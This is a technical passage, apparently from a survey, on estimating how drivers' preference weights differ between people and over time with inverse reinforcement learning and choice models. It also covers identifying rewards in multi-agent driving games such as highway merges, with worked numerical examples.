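Hess and van Cranenburgh found that a single set of pooled weights can predict new people's choices better than a random-coefficients model, which lets weights vary between people. They used records of real choices, with a median of 23 per person. The random-coefficients model fitted the estimation data 986 log-likelihood units better than the pooled model. But for people left out of the fit, it gave the options they chose an average probability of 0.739, while the pooled model gave them 0.778.

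Their explanation is that models allowing tastes to differ between people fit better mostly because they capture the similarity among one person's choices, which doesn't help predict a single choice by a stranger. Capturing this similarity accounted for more than 90% of the improvement in all 14 models they tested. If the assumed distribution of tastes has the wrong form, matching that similarity also distorts the estimated spread of tastes and makes forecasts for strangers worse.

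The distortion grew with the number of choices per person, so sparse data alone does not explain this advantage of pooling. In a survey with five choices per person, however, models that let weights differ between people forecast single choices slightly better than pooled models. The improvement was clear only when the forecast used the same person's earlier choices, and it grew with each choice observed.

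## Estimating different weights for different agents

Repeated choices by the same drivers can show that the drivers differ. In the population where half have a weight of 1 on each minute saved and half a weight of 3, the share of drivers who take the faster route on both of two one-minute trips is only 1.2 percentage points higher than it would be if all drivers were identical. Over ten trips, the gap grows to 15 points (32.9% against 17.9%), which an analyst could detect with a few dozen drivers.

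The evidence depends on each driver keeping the same weight from trip to trip. If every driver's weight switched at random between 1 and 3 before each trip, 70.9% of drivers would take the faster route twice, the same share as if the drivers were identical, so the variation would look like noise.

### How many trips, and what kind

With two trips per driver, an analyst can tell that drivers differ, but not what the groups are. A population with 20% of drivers at a weight of 0.49 and 80% at 2.17 gives the same shares over two one-minute choices as the half-and-half population. A third trip separates the two populations in principle, because the share of drivers who take the faster route all three times differs by 0.2 percentage points, but the analyst would need about 4,400 drivers for the difference between the populations to reach twice its standard error.

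*Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) gives general conditions for recovering the size of each group and its choice probabilities without assuming a formula for those probabilities. Whether these can be recovered depends on the number of periods, the number of values that the observed circumstances can take, and how differently the groups respond when the circumstances change.

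Their working paper, *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (2006), explains the role of circumstances. If they never vary, $M$ groups need $2M-1$ periods, so two groups need three trips and ten groups need 19. If they do vary, every sequence of circumstances adds its own equations, and three periods can be enough for many groups. For three periods, the condition is that this matrix has an inverse:

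$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&\lambda^1_{1}&\cdots&\lambda^1_{M-1}\\ \vdots&\vdots&&\vdots\\ 1&\lambda^M_{1}&\cdots&\lambda^M_{M-1}\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\lambda^m_j$ is the probability that group $m$ takes the faster route in circumstance $j$. There must also be a starting situation in which no two groups are equally likely to be found taking the faster route. Without that, the proof needs four periods.

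The matrix has no inverse if, for example, one group behaves exactly like a blend of two others. Suppose three groups have weights of 1, 2 and 3, and the faster route saves either one minute or two. When it saves one minute, the middle group takes it 88% of the time, as does a blend of one third of the first group and two thirds of the last. When it saves two minutes, the middle group takes it 98% of the time and the blend 96%. The matrix therefore has an inverse, but only because of this difference of two percentage points.

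The three-period result also assumes that one choice doesn't directly influence the next, and that all groups face the same transition rule. A driver who takes the faster route out of habit breaks the first assumption, and habit, like a lasting preference, makes people repeat their choices. Kasahara and Shimotsu show that six periods can be enough to separate habit from lasting differences between groups.

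These methods recover each group's choice probabilities. To infer weights from them, the analyst has to treat each group as a single agent, so the ambiguities of scale and shaping arise again for each group.

### A separate fit for each driver

The simplest estimator fits each driver's weights to that driver's trips alone, with no assumption about the population. For a single one-minute choice repeated $n$ times, the variance of the estimated weight is roughly

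$$s^2 \approx \frac{1}{n\,p\,(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the driver's probability of taking the faster route. Drivers who nearly always make the same choice are the hardest to measure, because their rare exceptions carry most of the information. Even with 40 trips, 14% of drivers with a weight of 3 never take the slower route and so have no finite estimate.

The separate estimates also vary more than the drivers' true weights do. Their variance is the true variance of the weights plus the average sampling variance. In the two-group population the true variance is 1, and by the formula, sampling error adds about 0.14 with 100 trips per driver and about 0.34 with 40. A histogram of separate estimates is therefore too wide, and it would have some width even if all the drivers were identical. An analyst can subtract the average $s^2$ to correct the overall variance, but that doesn't show which drivers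 are unusual.

### Mixture models

A mixture model assumes a small number of groups and estimates each group's weights and share of the population. The weights would be easy to fit if each agent's group were known, but the groups are hard to guess without the weights. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM) therefore alternates between estimating group membership and fitting the weights. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) applied EM to IRL.

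Let $D_i$ be the record of driver $i$, $\rho_j$ the share of group $j$ and $w_j$ its weights. The expectation step computes the probability that each driver belongs to each group, given the current guesses:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\rho_j\,P(D_i\mid w_j)}{\sum_l \rho_l\,P(D_i\mid w_l)}.$$

The maximisation step then updates the shares and refits the weights, counting driver $i$ in group $j$ to the extent $r_{ij}$:

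$$\rho_j \leftarrow \frac1N\sum_i r_{ij},\qquad w_j \leftarrow \arg\max_w \sum_i r_{ij}\log P(D_i\mid w).$$

With maximum-entropy IRL, the second update is ordinary feature matching on a weighted sample. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose each driver makes ten one-minute choices and the analyst starts with two equal groups at weights of 0.5 and 2. After one round on a very large sample, the weights are 0.78 and 2.42, and the second group holds 67% of the drivers. Further rounds move the weights towards 1 and 3 and the shares back towards one half. If the two groups had started with the same weight, they would never have separated, because every driver would have had the same $r_{ij}$.

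A poor starting point can also leave EM at a local maximum. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, cluster the demonstrations by their features to choose the starting point.

Even with the true weights, a driver's group remains uncertain. A driver who takes the faster route on all ten trips has a 93% probability of belonging to the second group. That probability falls to 66% for nine trips and 21% for eight. Assigning each driver to the more likely group would misclassify about 14% of them.

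Babeş-Vroman and colleagues cluster trajectories, and demonstrated the approach by learning a human driver's preferences in a simple highway simulator. If the data contain several trips by one driver, $D_i$ should include them all, because assigning each trip to a group separately discards the information that distinguishes lasting differences from noise. Some trips also provide almost no evidence about the driver's group, since drivers of every kind behave alike on an empty road. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) studies this kind of overlap, in which several intentions share a demonstration.

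The number of groups is another choice. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, combined Bayesian IRL with a *Dirichlet process*, a prior that allows any number of groups. In a standard version, the algorithm removes one record at a time and reassigns it at random. The probability of joining existing group $j$, which has $n_j$ other members, is proportional to

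$$n_j\,P(D_i\mid w_j),$$

and the probability of starting a new group is proportional to

$$\alpha\int P(D_i\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw,$$

where $p(w)$ is the prior over weights. The number $\alpha$ sets how readily new groups form.

Both the data and the prior influence the number of groups. With $\alpha=1$, the expected number of groups under the prior alone is about 7.5 for 1,000 drivers and 9.8 for 10,000. An analyst who reports eight driving styles should check whether the analysis still finds eight with a different $\alpha$.

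Recent methods still use groups but find them differently. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers the number of behavioural modes and a reward for each from unlabelled trajectories. Its modes can represent strategies as well as goals, so two modes may reflect the same preferences. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most methods for several intentions still handle only discrete states, which makes them hard to apply to driving, where states are continuous.

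### Random coefficients and hierarchical models

Tastes may vary smoothly, with no groups at all. A random-coefficients model draws each driver's weights from a continuous distribution $g(w\mid\theta)$ and estimates its parameters $\theta$, usually a mean and a covariance matrix. The likelihood is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\prod_i\int\Big[\prod_t P(\tau_{it}\mid w)\Big]\,g(w\mid\theta)\,dw,$$

where $\tau_{it}$ is trip $t$ by driver $i$. The product over trips is inside the integral because one set of weights has to explain all of a driver's trips. Moving the integral inside the product would treat every trip as the work of a new driver.

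The integral rarely has a closed-form solution, so analysts approximate it by drawing many sets of weights from $g$ and averaging the bracketed product. In IRL that can mean solving the soft Bellman equation for every draw. The covariance matrix also grows quickly with the number of features. With ten features, there are ten means and 55 variances and covariances to estimate.

A hierarchical Bayesian model adds a prior over $\theta$ and returns a distribution for each driver's weights and for the population's. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) sets up such a model for IRL with several experts who attempt the same task but have different preferences and biases.

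These models pull drivers with little data towards the population mean. If the population has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and a driver's own estimate $\tilde w_i$ has sampling variance $s_i^2$, then with bell-shaped errors the combined estimate is

$$\hat w_i=\frac{v}{v+s_i^2}\,\tilde w_i+\frac{s_i^2}{v+s_i^2}\,\mu.$$

For a driver with a weight of 1 in a population with variance 1, the estimate from the driver's own trips counts for about two thirds after ten trips and 95% after 100.

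The pull depends on the assumed shape of the distribution as well as its mean and variance. The table gives the estimated weight of a driver with ten one-minute trips under two populations, both with mean 2 and standard deviation 1:

| Trips on the faster route | Separate fit | Half at 1, half at 3 | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| 8 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| 9 | 2.20 | 2.31 | 2.19 |
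| 10 | not finite | 2.87 | 2.75 |

Both models give a sensible estimate for the driver who never takes the slower route. Their estimates differ for the driver with seven fast trips, whom the two-group model assigns almost entirely to the first group.

Pulled estimates are closer to the truth on average than separate ones, but they make unusual drivers look more typical than they are. In the two-group population, the pulled estimates have a standard deviation of 0.76 after ten trips, while the true standard deviation is 1. To describe the population, an analyst should therefore report the fitted distribution $g$ rather than a histogram of either pulled or separate estimates.

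The assumed shape matters even more for forecasts of unusual behaviour. When the faster route saves five minutes, 0.3% of drivers in the two-group population still take the slower one. The normal distribution predicts 3.0%, mostly because it gives 2.3% of drivers a negative weight, as if they enjoyed losing time. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation allows no negative weights and also predicts 0.3%. An analyst could hardly detect the problem from data on one-minute savings, where the two-group and normal populations produce almost the same overall share, about 84%. This makes it less surprising that Hess and van Cranenburgh found that a badly shaped distribution can predict strangers' choices worse than pooled weights do.

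Newer IRL methods combine neural networks with unobserved differences between agents. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction readers by Lee and colleagues (2026), which estimates rewards from the text of the chapters and lets readers differ in ways the data don't record. These differences affect the pricing advice. Free access to weak episodes can increase later purchases by readers who are willing to pay a lot. To separate current rewards from future ones, the method uses an exit option with a known reward of zero as a reference point.

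*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) infers an unobserved type for each population of agents, with taxi trajectories as one motivation. Because the type belongs to a whole population, the method would not separate two kinds of driver in the same traffic.

### Distributions of driving costs

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, estimated different weights from recorded cars. They selected 270 trajectories of drivers who had little interaction with others at roundabouts in Germany and the United States, and used 210 for fitting and 60 for testing. The cost function had three features: squared deviation from a desired speed, squared acceleration and squared jerk, each averaged over the trajectory. They derived the desired speed from the curvature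 of the road.

They compared three methods. The baseline fitted one set of weights to all the trajectories. The second fitted a mixture of three bell-shaped clusters to the trajectories' features, then ran IRL within each cluster, using an approximation around the recorded path. The third ran IRL on each trajectory separately. To predict a new car's path, it found the trajectories with the most similar features and averaged their weights, with closer matches counting for more.

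| | Simulated data: mean error | Roundabouts: mean error |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | 0.056 m | 9.91 m |
| Clusters | 0.0098 m | 8.67 m |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0032 m | 6.46 m |

In the simulation, the true weights came from two groups, and the gains were large. On real cars, three clusters reduced the error by 12.5% and the nearest-neighbour method reduced it by 35%. The 35% figure is probably too high, because Sun and colleagues report the result for the number of neighbours that worked best, 19, and there were only 60 test trajectories.

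In the simulation, predictions were best with a single neighbour. With real cars, adding more neighbours improved the predictions, which Sun and colleagues attribute to sparse data and measurement noise. Averaging over neighbours has much the same effect as the pull towards the population mean. Both reduce the error in weights fitted to one short trajectory, which are too inaccurate to use alone.

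They also showed ten students with a technical background in autonomous driving 60 videos of trajectories generated from the fitted cost functions, and asked them to describe the driver's preference. The options were tracking a desired speed, minimising acceleration and no preference. The answers matched the clusters well, which shows that the three cost functions produce visibly different driving, but not that the people in the roundabouts had those preferences. In a second study, the same students judged that the new methods imitated the real recordings better than the single cost function did, which is more direct evidence about prediction.

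Pooled weights can still predict new people's choices well. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fitted one set of maximum-entropy weights to pairs of people driving small vehicles next to each other. The researchers refitted the model ten times, each time leaving out one pair, and ranked the left-out drivers' actual choices among the candidate manoeuvres. The average score was 0.898, where 1 is best and 0.5 is chance, and scores for individual pairs ranged from 0.848 to 0.934. The mean log-likelihood was −3.360 for left-out pairs, only slightly below the −3.346 for a fit to everyone. The study did not fit separate weights to each pair, so it does not show how much personal weights would have improved the predictions.

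### Weights that change

So far we have assumed that each driver's weights stay the same, but they may change as people learn, age and move house. The direct test compares one fit to the whole record with separate fits to the periods before and after a possible change. Suppose a driver's weight on a minute goes from 1 to 3 halfway through 100 choices between two options that differ by one minute. Separate fits raise the log-likelihood by about 5. Twice that gain is about 10, well above the usual threshold of 3.8 for one extra weight. If the analyst has to search for the date of the change, the threshold is higher, because some date will always fit better than the rest by chance.

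In *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers*, Pan, Li and colleagues tracked such changes in Shenzhen. They modelled how taxi drivers look for passengers, dividing the city into 1,158 cells and the day into five-minute intervals. In each step a driver moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put. Four "profile" features described the driver's own patterns, such as distance from home and time since the start of the shift. Six "habit" features described the city, including the number of pickups, the length of trips and the traffic.

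They fitted each driver separately for each month, using a method related to maximum-entropy IRL that does not need the transition probabilities. From the 2,151 drivers who were among the 3,000 highest hourly earners in both July and December 2016, they selected the 200 whose earnings rose most and 200 whose earnings hardly changed. For each group and feature, they tested whether the average weight in July differed from the average in each of the next five months.

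The stable group showed no significant change in any weight. Among the improvers, the weights on pickups, trip time and traffic changed significantly after more than three months, while the four profile weights did not. One improver, whose earnings rose from 41.84 to 52.24 yuan an hour, began looking for passengers in busy areas during the morning rush.

The clear change in behaviour could come from a change in preferences or from better knowledge of where the passengers are. The pickup feature is computed from the records of all drivers, so a driver who doesn't yet know where to find passengers will appear to care little about pickups. As the driver learns, the fitted weight rises, even if the driver wanted passengers just as much at the start. Better knowledge seems the more natural explanation, because the drivers were trying to earn money all along.

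The statistical results should also be read with some caution, because ten features over five months make 50 tests per group, and two or three would be significant at the 5% level by chance. A test of the average can also miss changes in opposite directions because they cancel out. Pan and colleagues say that their method needs data from drivers whose strategy has settled, which fits poorly with a group selected because it was improving.

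Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite Likmeta and colleagues' *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) as work on agents whose goals shift over time. Its title also mentions multiple experts, which is a closely related problem. Weights can differ between people or between periods of one person's life, and fitting them separately for each person and period handles both cases.

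Weights can also change within a single trip. A driver may look for an exit for a minute and then cruise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* uses EM to learn several reward functions and the probabilities of switching between them, which divides each trajectory into segments. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) lets the active reward change at every step, depending on the observed context. If the reward can change whenever the behaviour does, it is easy to mistake a driver's response to a new situation for a change in the driver's weights.

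### Whether the groups are types of driver

A clustering method returns clusters whether or not the population contains distinct types. If the weights follow a smooth bell curve, a mixture model will still divide them into groups, and more data will usually support more groups. An analyst can check for this by comparing the mixture model with a random-coefficients model on trips left out of the fit.

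Distinct groups can also arise among drivers with identical tastes. Suppose that the analyst has many one-minute choices per driver and finds two equal groups with weights of 1 and 3. At least four populations would produce exactly these data:

- The drivers have weights of 1 and 3.
- All have a weight of 3, but half have a noise scale of 3 and half a noise scale of 1.
- All have a weight of 2, but the faster route saves half of them 30 seconds and the other half 90, depending on where they live. The analyst has recorded the average, one minute, for everyone.
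- All have a weight of 2 and save one minute, but half have an errand on the slower route worth 1 unit of utility and half have one on the faster route.

More trips of the same kind will never distinguish these explanations, but other evidence can. If the time saved doubles for everyone, 97.3% of drivers with errands take the faster route, compared with 93.9% under the other three explanations. A toll helps to distinguish a different taste for time from different noise. Better measurement of each driver's journey can show whether the third explanation is right and the difference lies in the roads. Recording the same people after they move can show this too, because a driver who moves to the other neighbourhood will then start to choose as the other group does.

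Sun and colleagues group trajectories by features before estimating any weights, so the third explanation is especially hard to rule out for their clusters. Drivers with the same weights will have different amounts of acceleration and jerk on different curves, or when they enter the roundabout at different speeds. The analysis has no repeated recordings of a known driver, so it can't show that a person would stay in the same cluster the next day.

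Benac and colleagues show that missing information can easily be mistaken for differences between agents. In their example, doctors give one treatment to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and another to the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, a quarter of the doctors appear to be making mistakes. Their method first fits one shared reward to all the trajectories and freezes it. For each trajectory, it then looks for the smallest adjustment to that reward that makes the recorded actions look close to optimal.

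They tested it on simulated agents that had to turn left or right depending on a fact missing from the data. Ordinary IRL correctly predicted 67.9% of actions in the area where the agents turned, and the adjusted rewards predicted 99.6%. The adjustments formed two clusters when the agents made a single turn, and four when two independent hidden facts controlled two turns. In the second case, an analyst who treated each cluster as a type of agent would have counted four types, although every agent had the same reward.

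Their results also suggest a practical test of whether the apparent differences shrink when more context is recorded. In data on the treatment of low blood pressure in intensive care, the average adjustment was 13.7 when the model included only the time. Adding measurements with little bearing on the decision reduced it only to 13.6, while adding all the recorded measurements reduced it to 5.6. The remaining adjustment could come from unrecorded context or real differences between clinicians. The method can't distinguish between these explanations because it assumes a shared reward from the start, and a separate adjustment for each trajectory is mathematically much the same as a separate reward.

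Agents can also be grouped by skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019) assumes that all agents want the same thing but differ in how well they achieve it. It ranks taxi drivers in Hangzhou by the share of the day they spent without a passenger, then looks for a reward that separates the ranks as much as possible. Data from weaker drivers is useful because it includes bad options that experts never take. But a driver who accepts a longer wait to stay near home would count as unskilled, and the ranking alone can't correct that.

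Comparing drivers in the same situation removes many differences between roads, though not differences in what each driver could see or how much of a hurry they were in. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) makes this comparison with a reward model that turns trajectories into measures of style. Within a given scenario, drives of the same style differed less than drives of different styles. The model's measures also agreed closely with the reference measures when the researchers compared individual people.

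The most demanding test of driver groups is whether they help predict behaviour in a new situation. An analyst could assign drivers to groups using only their weekday commutes, then predict how the same people drive at weekends on other roads. If the groups reflect lasting preferences, the labels should improve those predictions compared with pooled weights, but the improvement should largely disappear if the groups reflect the commute. The test needs records of the same person in several situations, which short recordings of passing vehicles cannot provide.

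## Agents who react to one another

The earlier sections treated other road users as part of the transition rule, like the length of the ramp, but this is often wrong at a merge. The driver behind the gap may slow down because the merging car has started to move across, and the merging driver may move across because they expect this. An inferred weight therefore depends on what the analyst assumes the other driver would have done if the merging driver had acted differently.

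### One merge, three models

Suppose a driver at the end of a ramp can go or yield. Yielding costs 2 seconds of delay, and the analyst knows that the driver dislikes each second by 1 unit. Going brings 3 seconds of closeness if the freeway driver holds speed, and 1 second if the freeway driver eases off. The analyst wants to know $c$, the dislike of a second of closeness, and has recordings of 100 merges:

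| | Freeway driver holds speed | Freeway driver eases off |
|---|---|---|
| Merging driver yields | 60 | 10 |
| Merging driver goes | 10 | 20 |

The simplest model takes the freeway car's recorded path as fixed and models the merging driver's choice given that path. The log-odds of yielding are then $3c-2$ if the freeway driver holds speed and $c-2$ if not. The best fit, $c=1.27$, predicts yielding in 86% of the first group of merges and 32% of the second, almost exactly the recorded rates.

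In a leader-follower model, one driver moves first. If the merging driver leads, the freeway driver eases off in 20 of 30 merges, so merging brings an average of 1.67 seconds of closeness. A merging driver who still yields 70% of the time must dislike closeness more, and the fit gives $c=1.71$.

In a *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE), both drivers choose with noise, and each responds to the other's actual choice probabilities. Let $g$ be the probability that the merging driver goes, $q$ the probability that the freeway driver eases off, and $a$ the freeway driver's dislike of easing off. If both dislike closeness equally and choose at the same moment, then

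$$\log\frac{g}{1-g}=2-c\,(3-2q),\qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q}=-a+2cg.$$

Both probabilities are 0.3 in the recordings, which gives $c=1.19$ and $a=1.56$.

The same yielding therefore implies a weight of 1.19, 1.27 or 1.71, depending on the model. The recordings are evidence against the simultaneous game, which predicts that the freeway driver eases off equally often whatever the merging driver does. In fact, the freeway driver eases off in 67% of cases when the other driver merges and 14% when the other driver yields. The replay and leader-follower models both fit this difference. In the replay model, the freeway driver's easing off leads the other driver to merge, while in the leader-follower model, the merge causes the easing off. Precise timing would help to tell these two models apart, although a freeway driver may also slow down in anticipation of a merge.

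The choice of model also determines whether the analyst can detect courtesy. In a replay, the freeway car brakes exactly as recorded whether the other driver goes or yields. A weight on making that car brake therefore has no effect on the predicted choice, so the analyst can't estimate that weight from the data.

### How far ahead drivers reason

Equilibrium assumes that each driver has correct expectations about the other. *Level-k* models replace this with a limited chain of reasoning. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects, a level-1 driver responds as if the other driver were level-0, and so on. In the quantal version, each response is also noisy.

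Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, inferred each driver's intelligence level together with the weights. For each recorded merge, their algorithm starts with equal probabilities on the possible levels and updates them after each action. It then adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions more likely, averaged over the levels. The features were progress, comfort and safety. The data came from recordings of a forced merge, with 30 interactions used for fitting and 15 for testing.

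They compared this with two alternatives. One treated every driver as level 1. The other assigned leader and follower roles in advance and fitted each driver against the other's recorded path, so in practice it replayed the other driver's path.

| | Levels inferred | Everyone at level 1 | Roles assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the recorded paths | 10.86 | 17.38 | 24.02 |
| Correct predictions of who yields | 93% | 73% | 60% |

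In one test merge, both drivers sped up, then the freeway driver slowed to let the other in. With everyone at level 1, both simulated drivers held back until the end of the ramp forced the merging car to move. In the replay, each simulated driver made room for the other's recorded path, and the wrong car yielded.

The weights also differed across the three cases. With inferred levels, the merging driver balanced safety, progress and comfort, while the freeway driver cared mainly about progress and comfort. With everyone at level 1, both drivers appeared to care mostly about safety and comfort. With assigned roles, the freeway driver's weights emphasised either safety or progress, depending on the random starting point.

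Tian and colleagues suggest that drivers with right of way leave safety to the others. That is plausible, but the true weights are unknown, and better predictions don't show whether it is right. A freeway driver who is confident that merging cars will give way can behave like one who cares little about safety. In the model, such confidence can come only from reasoning depth. If it actually comes from the rules of the road, the inferred safety weight may be wrong. The test set also has only 15 merges, so the gap between 93% and 73% is about three merges.

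### A game that reduces to a single driver

Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, combined quantal response equilibrium (QRE) with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to predict cut-ins on German highways. Song selected situations in which, for at least a second, there was a gap of 1 to 4.5 seconds in the next lane and a moderate speed difference between the two cars. A lane change completed within the next three seconds counted as a cut-in. Of the roughly 880,000 samples, 21.5% were cut-ins.

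The game has little influence on the result. In three of Song's four IRL models, cutting in has the same utility $U$ whether the trailing driver yields or not. If $P$ is the probability of yielding, the expected utility is

$$P\,U+(1-P)\,U=U.$$

The trailing driver's response cancels out, which leaves one driver making an ordinary choice around moving obstacles. The trailing driver's weights don't affect predicted cut-ins, so records of cut-ins can't determine them.

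The most accurate model was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 78.5% for always predicting "no cut-in". Song argues that this lower accuracy comes with detecting a rare event, which is a reasonable but incomplete defence. The model detected 24% of the cut-ins, and 51% of its alarms were correct. Another model, which added features from the preceding half-second, detected 49% of the cut-ins, and 42% of its alarms were correct.

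The fitted weights are harder to defend. Song limited every weight to between −2 and 2. In the simplest model, several weights are exactly 2, including the one on safety when cutting in, so the limit determined their values. The training also gave extra importance to cut-ins, which pushed the predicted probabilities above the actual frequencies. The weights therefore reflect the analyst's preference for catching cut-ins as well as the drivers' preferences.

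Song's main comparison is with an earlier game model whose utilities come from a physical model of car-following. That model reportedly detected 39% of cut-ins, with only 4.4% of its alarms correct. Those figures can't both be right if 21.5% of test samples are cut-ins, because nearly 10% of alarms would have been correct even if every sample without a cut-in had set off a false alarm.

### Courtesy, caution and belief

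Psychologists use *social value orientation* (SVO) to describe how people trade their own benefit against that of others. In driving models it is usually an angle $\alpha$:

$$R=\cos\alpha\;R_{\text{own}}+\sin\alpha\;R_{\text{others}}.$$

At 0° a driver cares only about their own reward, at 45° equally about both, and at 90° only about others. At a negative angle the driver gains from others' losses. Schwarting and colleagues popularised the idea in driving research in 2019, with a game-theoretic model in which an automated car estimates other drivers' angles from their movements.

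*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) estimates the angle with Bayesian IRL and uses it to predict where a car will go next. Its term for the driver's own reward might penalise harsh acceleration or deviation from a desired speed, while its term for others rewards safe headways and considerate lane changes. But a safe headway also protects the driver who keeps it, so a nervous driver with no regard for anyone else would get a large angle and look considerate. Because the squares of the sine and cosine add up to one, the formula also fixes the overall size of the two weights, so an unusually consistent driver may get the wrong angle.

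Even with cleaner features, yielding has several explanations. Suppose that the freeway driver eases off only when the other car goes, and then two times out of three. All three drivers in this table yield on 70% of mornings:

| Reason for yielding | Dislike of a second of closeness | Dislike of making the other ease off | Believed chance that the other eases off | Yields if the other is sure to ease off |
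|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 1.71 | 0 | 67% | 43% |
| Courtesy | 1 | 1.77 | 67% | 68% |
| Pessimism | 1 | 0 | 8% | 27% |

Observing more mornings of the same kind would never distinguish the three drivers. The last column shows what would happen if the freeway car always eased off, as an automated car might, and the merging driver knew it. The pessimist then mostly goes. The cautious driver goes more often than before but still dislikes the remaining second of closeness. The courteous driver hardly changes, because the merge now always makes the other car slow down. Real drivers probably combine all three motives, and separating them takes more than one such change.

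In *Pride and Prejudice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) add that a driver may also slow down to find out what the other driver will do. Their model of lane changes includes beliefs about the other driver's preferences and a reward for learning about those preferences. In one recorded lane change on a US freeway, the driver slowed down early. The model also slowed, but a version without the learning reward stayed in its lane and accelerated. After three seconds, the full model's predicted position was up to 6 metres closer to the driver's actual position. A researcher who fitted a model without that reward might have attributed the early braking to courtesy.

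Li and colleagues include courtesy as a penalty for making surrounding cars brake, but they require its weight to be negative. The fit can therefore estimate how considerate a driver is, but can't identify a driver as indifferent or hostile. They also warn that a pure leader-follower game may produce aggressive driving, because the leader assumes the other driver will only react. An automated car that plans with such a model could cut in on a driver who won't brake.

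### What identifies payoffs in a dynamic game

For a single agent, behaviour in different environments can remove the ambiguity of shaping. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, show that a game needs a further kind of variation. A player's choices depend on payoffs averaged over what the rival might do. If the freeway driver eases off with probability $q$, the merging driver's choices depend on

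$$q\,u_{\text{ease}}+(1-q)\,u_{\text{hold}},$$

where $u_{\text{ease}}$ and $u_{\text{hold}}$ are the payoffs from going in the two cases. One value of $q$ gives one equation for two unknowns. The analyst needs places or periods in which freeway drivers behave differently but the merging driver's payoffs are the same.

Liu and Lin count how many. Suppose there are $n$ states, and that payoffs can depend on the rivals' actions in $K$ independent ways, including a constant. The analyst must then observe at least

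$$\left\lceil\frac{nK-1}{n-1}\right\rceil$$

different rival policies. For one rival with two actions, $K=2$ and the answer is three. Two would be enough for the single equation above, but in a dynamic game the rival's policy also affects the value of future states, which adds another unknown. With three such rivals, $K$ is 4 if their effects simply add up, and 8 if every combination matters separately. The analyst then needs five or nine policies, provided there are at least $K$ states.

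Different rival policies and changes in the transition rule, such as a longer ramp, can't substitute for each other. If payoffs can depend on the rivals' actions in any way, the analyst needs at least two transition rules to remove the ambiguity of shaping. These results assume a known discount factor and a payoff function that is the same in every setting but can vary freely across states and the player's own actions. As with a single agent, payoffs that are a weighted sum of a few features require less variation, so one rival policy was enough to estimate $c$ in the merge example.

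Meeting these conditions does not guarantee precise estimates in practice. If freeway drivers ease off 30% of the time at one ramp and 31% at another, the two equations have a unique solution, but any error in the measured choices is divided by 0.01. With rates of 30% and 70%, it is divided by 0.4, so the first pair of ramps would need about 1,600 times as much data for the same precision. Liu and Lin prove more generally that with a tenth of the variation in rivals' behaviour, the analyst needs about 100 times as much data to measure the effect of one rival, and about 10,000 times as much to measure an effect that depends on two rivals jointly. Adding more transition rules does not change these scaling rates.

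They examined the problem using American Airlines' decisions to serve routes between 2016 and 2019, with Southwest as the rival. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarters, so its behaviour varied little. Some payoff differences that depended on Southwest were formally identified, but the confidence interval for the most favourable of these was 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's observed choices spanned 8.9. Narrowing the interval to that span would take roughly 35 times as much information. Traffic recordings could have the same weakness, since drivers at one site probably share habits about who gives way.

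### Several equilibria

A game can have more than one equilibrium for the same weights. If delay, closeness and easing off each have a weight of 3, the QRE equations above have three solutions. In one, merging drivers go 93% of the time and freeway drivers ease off 93% of the time. In another, both figures are 7%, and in the third they are 50%. Two towns whose drivers have the same weights could therefore settle into opposite customs.

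An analyst who knows which recordings come from which town can use the difference between the towns, because it supplies two rival policies with the same payoffs. Suppose instead that the analyst pools the recordings, with 80% from the yielding town and 20% from the other. Merging drivers then go 24% of the time overall. An analyst who treats this as one equilibrium, and knows the ratios between the weights, would estimate all of them at 2.2 instead of 3. Mixing the two customs would make drivers look noisier than they are.

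Liu and Lin describe a related problem that arises when markets differ in type and the analyst can't observe the types. A mixture of equilibria from different types is generally not an equilibrium of any single model, so the average behaviour doesn't reveal a common payoff. Similarly, if two freeway sites have different mixtures of driver types, drivers will seem to follow different policies at the two sites even if every type behaves the same way at both. An analyst who treats this as a real difference in policy when estimating payoffs will get the wrong payoffs.

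Even an analyst who knew one driver's payoffs perfectly could predict only how that driver would respond to any given behaviour by the others, not which equilibrium would follow a change to the ramp.

### Congestion

Each driver on a road network slightly affects the travel times of thousands of others. Tran and colleagues suggest modelling households and fleets as games with named players, and anonymous congestion with traffic-assignment or *mean-field* models. In a mean-field model, each driver responds to the distribution of everyone's behaviour.

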